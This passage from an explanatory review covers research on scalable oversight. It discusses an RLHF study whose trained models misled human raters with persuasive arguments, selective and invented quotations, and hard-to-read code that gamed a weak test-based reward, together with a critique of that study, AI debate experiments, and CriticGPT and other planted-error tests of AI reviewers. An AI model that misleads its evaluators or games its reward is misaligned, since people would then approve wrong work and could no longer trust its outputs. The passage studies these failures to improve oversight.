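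The starting model's program for the same problem was also wrong, and raters rejected it. Wen and colleagues report that the raters saw it look one or two places back in the list even for the first customer, and concluded that it would crash. Python treats position −1 as the last item in a list, so the program would not crash there. It was wrong because it also mishandled some payments of 100. The study counted the rejection as a detected error even though the raters' reason was mistaken. At least some of the advantage in detecting the starting model's errors may therefore have come from code that looked suspicious, rather than from understanding what was wrong.

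The trained model's wrong programs were generally harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branches. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on tests instead. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58% for the starting model's program.

This pattern follows from the reward. The training favoured programs that passed two easy tests, and the raters' own tests were similar. A program that handles simple inputs but fails on harder ones gets the full reward and, often, the rater's approval.

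Wen and colleagues also tried to identify wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

### Missing passages in the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who wrote the critique *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this work and began by running its published code. They noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. These results led them to examine what text the models had received.

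The reward models never received the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. They could not check the argument against the passage, so they could reward it only for sounding right.

The model that answered the questions had usually seen too little of the passage. The code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average passage has more than 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each shortened passage contained enough information to determine the answer, and it judged that 86–88% did not. GPT-4o may have misjudged some of them, but it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full text.

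So for most questions the model could only guess, and the reward model could not distinguish good guesses from bad ones. The model could reliably earn more reward only by writing more persuasive arguments. Guessing also explains why both versions' accuracy was close to 50%, as expected with two options.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the training for one of the three experiments, the one that used passages and the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also had the model write its reasoning before its answer, and gave the reward model new instructions. In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but again left out the text that had been missing from the original training.

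| Training | Accuracy afterwards | Did accuracy fall as reward rose? |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | about 50% | Yes, slightly |
| New model and instructions, text still missing | close to 50% | No |
| New model and instructions, full passages | 72% | No |

With the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Training that had previously produced only more persuasive answers now produced more correct ones.

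This evidence does not support the critique's claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking, meaning the rise in reward without a rise in quality. In the middle run the text was still missing, yet accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so either the newer model or the new instructions must have made a difference. The instructions told the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word, which would discourage the model being trained from inventing them. Chandna and colleagues did not test these changes separately, partly because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors. But the large improvement in accuracy clearly depended on having the full text.

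They examined the programming experiment much less closely. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But they did not retrain the programming model, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, even though it had never seen the passages.

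They also did not repeat the human study, so their runs show whether reward and accuracy rose or fell, but not whether people would have approved more wrong answers from the repaired model.

### The authors' reply

A copy of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the flaws in the reward models were intentional because they were creating a "model organism", a model deliberately given a problem so that researchers can study it. In their view, the deception was still unintended because they had not told the model to deceive anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. The model came to mislead people after they trained it against the flawed reward models.

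They also defend the design as realistic, pointing out that common training software shortens long texts and that many AI companies cannot afford to train on full passages, though the largest probably can. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who do not have time to check a long article.

The last argument does not fit their own human study very well. Their raters were short of time, but they had the passage and could look for a quotation in it, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. According to Chandna and colleagues, the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had even more help, including a tool that showed which quotations were genuine.

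The description of the experiment as a model organism is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, which presents its method as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with studies that induce misleading behaviour on purpose. A table in the appendix lists no passage among the reward model's inputs, so that omission was not completely hidden. But the paper doesn't mention shortening the passages for the model that answered the questions.

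Other researchers had accepted the paper's findings before the critique appeared. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, uses the result as evidence of an illusion of improvement in standard RLHF pipelines.

### Ordinary RLHF and the raters' miss rates

The paper supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people. The second is that raters working under the experiment's conditions approved its wrong outputs at the reported rates.

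The critique seriously weakens the first claim, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text. The passage experiments are better evidence about a narrower situation, in which the model usually cannot answer the questions and the judge cannot check its answers. That situation may well arise in practice, for example when a problem is too hard for both the model and its raters, but most people would not call it a standard pipeline.

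The programming result is more reliable because the missing text was a smaller problem there. Its reward came from a rule about two easy tests, not from a model trained on human feedback, so it still doesn't test RLHF directly. But the rule matched raters' verdicts fairly closely, so training on those verdicts would plausibly have had a similar effect.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. They object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens when developers train on the judgements of hired raters.

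The second claim does not depend on whether the training was realistic. The raters had the full passages, and the reference answers came from people who had read them. Raters approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers from the trained models, compared with 41% to 47% of those from the starting model. They judged answers to the same questions without knowing which model had written each one. This is good evidence that the way a wrong answer is presented can greatly change how often people catch it.

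Those rates may not apply to other models, and only another human study could show whether they do. A model that had read the whole passage would make fewer mistakes. Its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot because they would be based on the actual text, but they could also be easier to spot because the model would probably invent less evidence.

### Similar studies with human judges

Nobody appears to have published such a study yet, with either the original training or the repaired version. Some related experiments test people on AI outputs or measure how RLHF changes those outputs.

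*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to solve school maths problems. In some rounds they rewarded it for wrong solutions that a smaller AI model would accept. As this training went on, the errors became subtler, and people judged the solutions less accurately. Unlike Wen and colleagues, these researchers set out to produce misleading solutions, so their result doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce them too. But it supports the narrower point that training a model to fool a weak automated checker can also make its errors harder for people to find.

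The same researchers found that rewarding only correctness produced solutions that people with limited time found hard to evaluate. Wen and colleagues saw something similar on the passages, where raters often could not decide whether answers from the model trained on reference answers were right. Training a model to be right may therefore leave reviewers uncertain, even if it misleads them less often. The maths researchers got more readable solutions by also rewarding the model when its correct solutions convinced the smaller model, but this made it somewhat less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid that loss of accuracy by having a second model rewrite finished solutions in a form that is easier to check. It does not measure how much this helps human readers, leaving that to future work.

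*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found more misleading language after RLHF, including vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but give a false impression. The share of responses with a perfect rating also rose, to more than 80%. This fits the pattern of approval rising while honesty does not, but the paper measured how often misleading language appeared and how satisfied the evaluators were, not how many wrong answers they failed to catch.

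*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested people more directly, though it did not test RLHF. Participants answered questions with the help of AI responses of different lengths. When the AI response was correct, they answered correctly about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on its length, but they did markedly worse when it was wrong. Medium-length responses led to better answers overall than short ones, but long responses had no comparable advantage, so a fuller explanation did not reliably help people notice that the AI was wrong.

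## Debate experiments: judging an argument for a wrong answer

The raters in the RLHF experiment read arguments from a model that had chosen its own answer. In a debate experiment, the researchers assign each speaker an answer to defend, and they can assign one they know is wrong. This wrong answer is the planted flaw. The reviewer, called the judge in these studies, chooses between two answers but cannot read everything the speakers have read.

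Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue opposite sides, and the hope is that exposing a lie is easier than maintaining one. To test this, researchers usually create the knowledge gap artificially by letting the debaters study a long story that the judge can only skim or never sees. Most of the stories and questions come from QuALITY, the collection used in the RLHF experiment.

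The papers usually compare debate with advice from a single adviser, which they call consultancy. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. A judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time with either method. With a single adviser, a judge can miss a wrong answer or raise a false alarm about a right one, whereas a judge who chooses the wrong answer in a debate makes both errors at once.

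### Short, timed debates

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The 194 judges could consult the story, but only for 90 seconds.

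With the story alone, judges answered 63–70% of questions correctly, depending on the method the researchers used to choose the incorrect option. Adding the quotations raised this to 72–74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

The two arguments in this experiment never answered each other, which might explain why they didn't help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added written rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The 16 screened judges had up to five minutes for each judgement. They chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with only the quotations, a difference that could be due to chance.

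### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges could not open the story. The debaters were mostly members of New York University's debate team. Software highlighted any words they copied from the story, so the judge knew which quotations were genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions and decide whether to hear more.

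In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step picked the version most likely to persuade. Software again marked the genuine quotations, and the researchers told the 21 judges to trust only those.

| Judge accuracy | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
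|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers | 84% | 74% | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The 60% figure for judges without help comes from a separate batch of questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges without help, but in 91% of their debates the judges began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no idea at the start which answer was right.

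The advantage of human debate in the first row was barely statistically significant. Michael and colleagues also started the single-adviser sessions several months after the debates, when the mix of participants had changed. Khan and colleagues found the same 10-point gap with much stronger statistical support.

These averages understate how much debate helped judges reject wrong answers. Human advisers who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, whereas judges of human debates chose the wrong answer only 16% of the time. When the adviser was right, judges must have agreed about 88% of the time to produce the overall 74% accuracy. That is slightly better than the 84% accuracy in debates, probably because a debate always includes someone arguing for the wrong answer. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, wrong advisers fooled judges at most 44% of the time, since a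 higher rate would have pulled average accuracy below 78% even if judges had believed every honest adviser.

In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could spot its clumsy false arguments but never fully trusted its honest ones. Because GPT-4 was so unconvincing as an adviser, adding a second speaker helped little.

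Judges who heard one skilled adviser mostly went wrong because they lacked access to the evidence. This contributed to 52% of the mistakes with human advisers, and to 74% of those with a single adviser in the later experiment. Like the trained model in the RLHF experiment, the advisers quoted selectively, leaving out passages that would have refuted their answer, so someone else had to supply them. In debates, the most common problem was that the debater arguing for the right answer had overlooked a useful quotation.

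Judges were also too confident. Michael and colleagues scored them by

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Answering "50%" at once scores −1. Giving 95% to the right answer scores about −0.07, but giving 95% to the wrong one scores −4.3. The average was −0.89 for human debates and −1.24 for human advisers. So judges who questioned an adviser for about four rounds, and were right 74% of the time, scored worse than if they had admitted at the start that they had no idea.

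### Which changes mattered

The later debates were longer, with verified quotations, stronger debaters and less time pressure on judges. Researchers have tested some of these changes separately, though often only with AI judges.

| Change | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| More rounds | Adding rebuttals did not help | Most accurate after one or two rounds |
| Quotations | Helped in the 90-second experiment | Accuracy fell without them |
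| Stronger debaters | Accuracy fell with weaker ones | Accuracy rose |
| More time | 60, 90 or 120 seconds made little difference | not tested |
| Questions from the judge | No gain | Slight loss |

The evidence is best that quotations and skilled debaters help judges. When Khan and colleagues used two weaker models as debaters, human judges did worse than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. AI judges did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, and better when they could only quote. This fits the 90-second experiment, in which quotations helped people and arguments did not. Nobody seems to have tested human judges with and without the mark that shows a quotation is genuine, so it is unclear how much the checking itself helps.

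The time test provides little evidence about judges with unlimited time. Judges with a 90-second limit typically finished in about a minute, so the limit may not have constrained most of them, but two minutes is still very short for a 5,000-word story.

Hiding the story may have mattered more than anything in the table. Judges in the two-turn experiment were right about 75% of the time without any arguments, so debate could improve their accuracy less. Michael and colleagues suspect that their own judges relied on the debate because they had nothing else. Debate may therefore be most useful when a reviewer can't consult the source, and may add little otherwise, but no experiment has varied access to the story while keeping everything else the same.

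Much of debate's benefit may come from hearing both sides, even if they never respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this with an AI judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. On harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with a separate adviser for each answer, and 65.7% with a debate. On easier questions, two separate advisers did about as well as a debate.

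Debate accuracy also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues combined several people's verdicts on the same question and gave more weight to the confident ones. The judges must have made many of their mistakes on different questions, because combining their verdicts corrected so many.

### Advisers who are usually right

Outside an experiment, few people would keep an adviser who was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this comparison to represent a worst case of RLHF, but it makes debate look better than it would against a more reliable adviser. Their figures give a rough idea of how much. If the adviser is right with probability *q*, and judges behave as before, their accuracy is

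0.88*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*)

A judge with the adviser alone matches debate's 84% accuracy when *q*, the share of questions the adviser gets right, is about 0.86. Above that, the judge does better on average with the adviser alone. Debate would still catch more of the wrong answers, which may matter more when a single wrong answer can do great damage.

Some researchers have moved away from this comparison. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people get an adviser that chooses which answer to defend. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other methods of supervision. They propose measuring how much each method favours a speaker who tells the truth.

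### Debates about science and health

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a problem with debate when they had people argue about counterintuitive physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps, and the opponent would know that it was wrong without being able to say where. A judge can't easily tell such an argument from a long but sound one. Michael and colleagues saw little of this problem in their reading-comprehension debates, perhaps because a quotation from the story can often settle a dispute.

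More recent studies have used factual claims that people already have opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after talking to either one copy of GPT-4o as an adviser or two copies in a debate. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but changed little with a single adviser (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

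The single adviser had two large effects that nearly cancelled out in the average. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong. About half of the judges who had started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it. Judges therefore accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with 30% in debates. By the same calculation as before, though, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would have matched debate's overall accuracy.

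Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It beat the single adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream views but by only about 5 among sceptics, which could have been chance. Sceptics also became more accurate with a single adviser, though it is unclear why.

AI advisers have also become better at defending wrong answers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them to the right or the wrong option. People chose the wrong option 46% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35% of the time when a paid human did. Some would have chosen it anyway, which affects both figures equally. The study did not involve a debate, but its results make the clumsy lies of 2023 a poor guide to current models.

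In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest study with human judges, participants chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

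The low starting point exaggerates the gain. When there are two options, a group that guesses badly the first time will drift towards 50% just by guessing again. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them. They started close to 50% and rose to 63% and 54%. Average accuracy across all three groups rose from about 48% to 58%, so debate probably added about ten points. Discussing the debate afterwards added almost nothing. Combining the judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65% accuracy. The researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts check them, so some of the reference answers may be wrong.

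People judging these debates chose the wrong answer in 37% to 46% of cases, depending on the group, compared with 12% to 22% in the experiments with verified quotations from a story. The questions and judges differed too much between the experiments to say how much of this gap is due to the quotations. But Khan and colleagues expected debate to depend on evidence that the judge can trust, because otherwise a dishonest debater can make up a consistent alternative account.

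Replacing the human judge with an AI model has given mixed results. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found no benefit on code and logic problems unless the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The weakest judge in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) did about six points better when the two advisers worked through their disagreements together instead of trying to win, but stronger judges did slightly better with a debate.

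## OpenAI's inserted-bug experiment and later tests of AI critics

An AI critic reads a piece of work and writes comments pointing out possible errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such comments help people find flaws in summaries. OpenAI's annotators each wrote an honest summary and a misleading one, and recorded the hard-to-spot flaw they had put in the misleading one. Other annotators then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit, and half of them also saw up to eight comments from a model. These reviewers reported the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's comments and 27% without them.

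The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism of their misleading summaries was valid. They accepted 71% of criticisms when annotators had the model's comments and 73% when they didn't. Annotators with the comments wrote more criticisms, so invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary and valid ones from 0.62 to 0.96. The model had been trained on critiques by the same pool of annotators, so its comments may have helped partly by reminding them of standards they already applied.

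### Planting bugs that a model misses

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues studied code instead of summaries. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. The requests for these programs came from the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and at least half of each answer was Python code.

A contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, then tested whether an AI critic could find it. If the critic found the bug in all three attempts, the contractor was supposed to try a trickier one. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find.

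In one example, a function was supposed to return several separate empty lists. After the contractor's edit, it returned the same list several times. The result looks right when printed, but anything the user adds to one list appears in all of them.

This adversarial way of planting bugs should have made the test harder for AI critics than for people, because it removes bugs that the critic catches every time but not bugs that would be obvious to a person. However, CriticGPT had trained on many bugs of the same kind.

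The contractor who had planted a bug ranked several critiques of the faulty program, and could easily see which ones had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

### Contractors and critics on the same bugs

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. Other contractors, who did not know whether a person or a model had written each critique, then judged whether it mentioned the planted bug.

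CriticGPT caught the most bugs, and ordinary ChatGPT, prompted only to write a critique, also caught many more than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues describe the models' lead as substantial, but their bar chart of the catch rates doesn't give the percentages. Contractors who compared critiques of the same program preferred CriticGPT's to the human one more than 80% of the time, although such preferences also depend on style.

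The researchers read the human critiques to find out why the contractors had done so badly. They thought the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments. The next was that some contractors lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. The last was that some of the bugs were very hard to spot.

If the number of comments mattered most, some of the models' lead may come from more thorough reporting rather than better judgement. A critique with four comments has more chances to mention the planted bug than one with a single comment. Some contractors may have stopped once they found something wrong, as some of the BMJ's referees may have. The experiment can't show how many bugs the contractors would have found if they'd had to write as many comments as CriticGPT.

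McAleese and colleagues chose these contractors because they were typical of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT. The researchers are sure that some programmers could have beaten the models of the time. The result is therefore more relevant to RLHF than to code review by a program's own developers.

### Bugs that ChatGPT made by itself

The researchers also tested the critics on natural errors, using programs in which a rater had already noticed a clear problem. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of these comparisons. Its lead was probably smaller here than on planted bugs because these bugs were easier for people to catch.

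Because CriticGPT was trained on planted bugs, it learned to leave out several types of error that contractors had rarely planted. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT, which had much more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers made CriticGPT more thorough by adding a search. For each program, the search drew on 28 samples of the model's output and selected the critique with the highest value of

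predicted rating + *b* × number of passages criticised

where *b* is a bonus that the researchers can adjust. A higher bonus gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more invented ones. The main version of CriticGPT used a middling bonus and criticised about four passages per program. Nobody knows which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would mean repeating the whole process of collecting ratings at each one.

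### False alarms, and people working with the critic

In one published example, CriticGPT made a useful comment and a pointless one about a function written by GPT-4. The function was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also have opened a file in a folder called `/safedir-private`. CriticGPT pointed out that this check was insecure. It also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the request had not mentioned writing.

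Human critiques contained far fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the models' critiques. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate quite high.

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. They could keep, delete or rewrite its comments and add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The finished critiques were much more complete than the ones contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than those written by contractors alone.

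Teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms. Removing them did not clearly make the critiques more popular. On natural bugs, contractors preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's in 60% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's to an unaided person's in 63%. The contractors may have added few comments of their own partly because the AI's comments steered their attention.

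Human reviewers don't catch every false alarm. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary published with the research, says that trainers sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about a bug that didn't exist.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT also reviewed a large set of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of these did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

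This suggests that the first raters had missed many flaws, but it doesn't mean that a critique makes a person four times as likely to notice one. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT flagged half the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of all the answers, and some of the remaining difference would come from sending back only the flagged ones.

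There was also no reference answer, so a contractor who believed an invented problem would have added to the 24%. Even so, a critic that picks out suspicious answers is useful to a company that can't afford to have every answer rated twice. The researchers found that starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model rated highest raised the chance of finding a problem and reduced the number of invented ones.

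### No clear benefit on competition problems

McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether catching more bugs leads to better verdicts. They collected pairs of programs for difficult competition problems, each with one program that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct program and could not run the code. Giving them critiques of both programs did not significantly improve their choices.

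The researchers think the critic was too weak to find the bugs in such difficult programs. They had generated many programs to get a correct one for each problem, but used only one critique per program, from an early model without the search. This experiment also differed from the main one in that half the programs were correct. A false alarm about a correct program could push the contractor towards the wrong choice, whereas in the main experiment a critique could catch the planted bug and still contain an invented one.

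### From CriticGPT to a working code reviewer

CriticGPT read one short piece of code at a time, but many real bugs are visible only when a reader compares a change with the rest of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical use and presents OpenAI's next code reviewer, which can search the whole project and run code. Human evaluators found that this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and that training it specifically for review improved it further.

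The developers deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They wanted it to report problems for which this value is high:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a programmer takes ten minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right about a bug that would waste two hours saves, on average, 0.5 × 120 − 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 minutes. One with a 90% chance of being right about a problem that would waste five minutes saves 0.9 × 5 − 10 − 0.1 × 10 = −6.5 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out even though it is probably correct.

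When an AI reviewer checks code automatically during training, no programmer has to read its comments, so false alarms matter less. Trębacz and colleagues therefore use a separate, more sensitive checker for these checks.

In OpenAI's own work, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only indirect evidence that the comments were right, since a programmer may accept a harmless suggestion or ignore a real bug. The detection rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many bugs the reviewer missed.

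### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak measured what AI reviewers miss by planting 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each of ten papers. The tests took place between March and June 2026. They covered general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. These are some of the results:

| System | Planted errors caught, of 100 | Comments written on the ten papers |
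|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no extra reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extended thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

Systems that wrote more comments mostly caught more errors. The best one wrote about 51 comments on each paper, of which about seven matched a planted error. Litvak did not check whether the rest were false alarms or fair criticisms of the original paper, so the ranking may favour systems that object indiscriminately. The number of comments doesn't fully explain the results, though, since GPT-5.5 wrote fewer comments with high reasoning effort and caught slightly more errors.

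Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Different models found different errors, but running the same model three times found no additional ones. A journal using several AI reviewers should therefore choose different models.

Pooling also creates more work for editors. The eleven systems in the full results wrote 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, but an editor would still have to sort through them.

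### Why deleted information is easy to overlook

All eleven systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. If the systems had caught errors independently at their individual rates, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would have been about one in 6,500. Some errors were therefore much harder than others for every system.

One of the seven came from a paper that originally disclosed whether its authors had registered the study in advance and stated that they had reported all their measures, experimental conditions and exclusions. Litvak deleted both statements. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. None of the systems raised this.

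A deleted disclosure doesn't create a contradiction within the paper, as a wrong number might, so a reader can notice the gap only by knowing what such a paper should contain and checking whether it is there. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both the original and edited documents.

Some omissions were easier to catch, since the planted errors included other deletions that at least one system found. The paper doesn't give the number of deletions, so their detection rate is unknown. Specific questions might help, as those on the COBPeer form helped new reviewers of medical trials. An AI reviewer asked about advance registration might well have noticed that the disclosure was missing.

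Litvak used a model to decide which comments matched a planted error and checked only some of its decisions, so small differences between systems mean little. Another team got a similar result on papers from eight subject areas, with the best system finding 71.6% of the planted errors.

### Ninety errors in AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, planted errors in five AI papers that members of the team had co-written. They made three copies of each paper and put six errors in each copy, for 90 in total. Some were simple miscalculations or wrong citations, while others required advanced mathematics to spot.

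Their checker used GPT-5 twice. One instance listed possible mistakes, and another reviewed the list and removed false alarms. The checker ignored matters of judgement, such as whether an experiment was well designed. It found an average of 60% of the planted errors over three runs. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on references to the wrong equation, table or figure (54%). These differences may not be reliable, because there were only 90 errors spread over four types.

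Unlike Litvak, Bianchi and colleagues also measured false alarms, though on different papers. They examined all 316 of the checker's objections to 60 published papers where it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They confirmed 263 (83%), which leaves about one false alarm per paper. The team was judging its own system, and the checker's accuracy may differ on papers where it reports no potentially serious mistakes.

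These two results give a rough fish-tagging estimate. Across 2,500 published papers, the checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83% of those were real, it found about 3.9 real mistakes in each. If it also caught 60% of natural errors, the average paper contained about 6.5 (3.9/0.6), most of them minor. The estimate holds only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, which they were not in Mahmud's chip designs.

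### Choosing the sounder of two experiments

The checker built by Bianchi and colleagues did not judge whether an experiment could support its conclusion. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested that judgment with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published machine-learning paper and a copy in which a model had planted a flaw, such as letting a method see data from the final test or tuning one method more than its rival. A typical design had about 1,050 words, and the edit changed only 2% of them.

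The AI system had to choose the sounder design in each pair. It saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% and Claude Fable 5 on about 79%, although the researchers used Opus's answers for some questions that Fable declined to answer.

The order of the designs had a large effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer about 66% of the time when the researchers scored each answer separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of the pairs. One model described leaving failed runs out of a calculation as a warning sign, then praised the same choice when the researchers reversed the order.

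Models often noticed the planted flaw but chose the flawed design anyway. Some excused the flaw as common practice, while others took the flawed design's more detailed description of the questionable step as a sign of rigour. Counting only whether a reviewer mentions a flaw would therefore overstate how well these models judge research.

On the harder pairs, models did better when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw, and better still when the researchers also named the type of flaw. This resembles the security experiment, where telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities greatly increased the number they found. But the models here were already comparing two nearly identical texts, which showed them where to look. When Opus 5 scored each design separately, it gave the original the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

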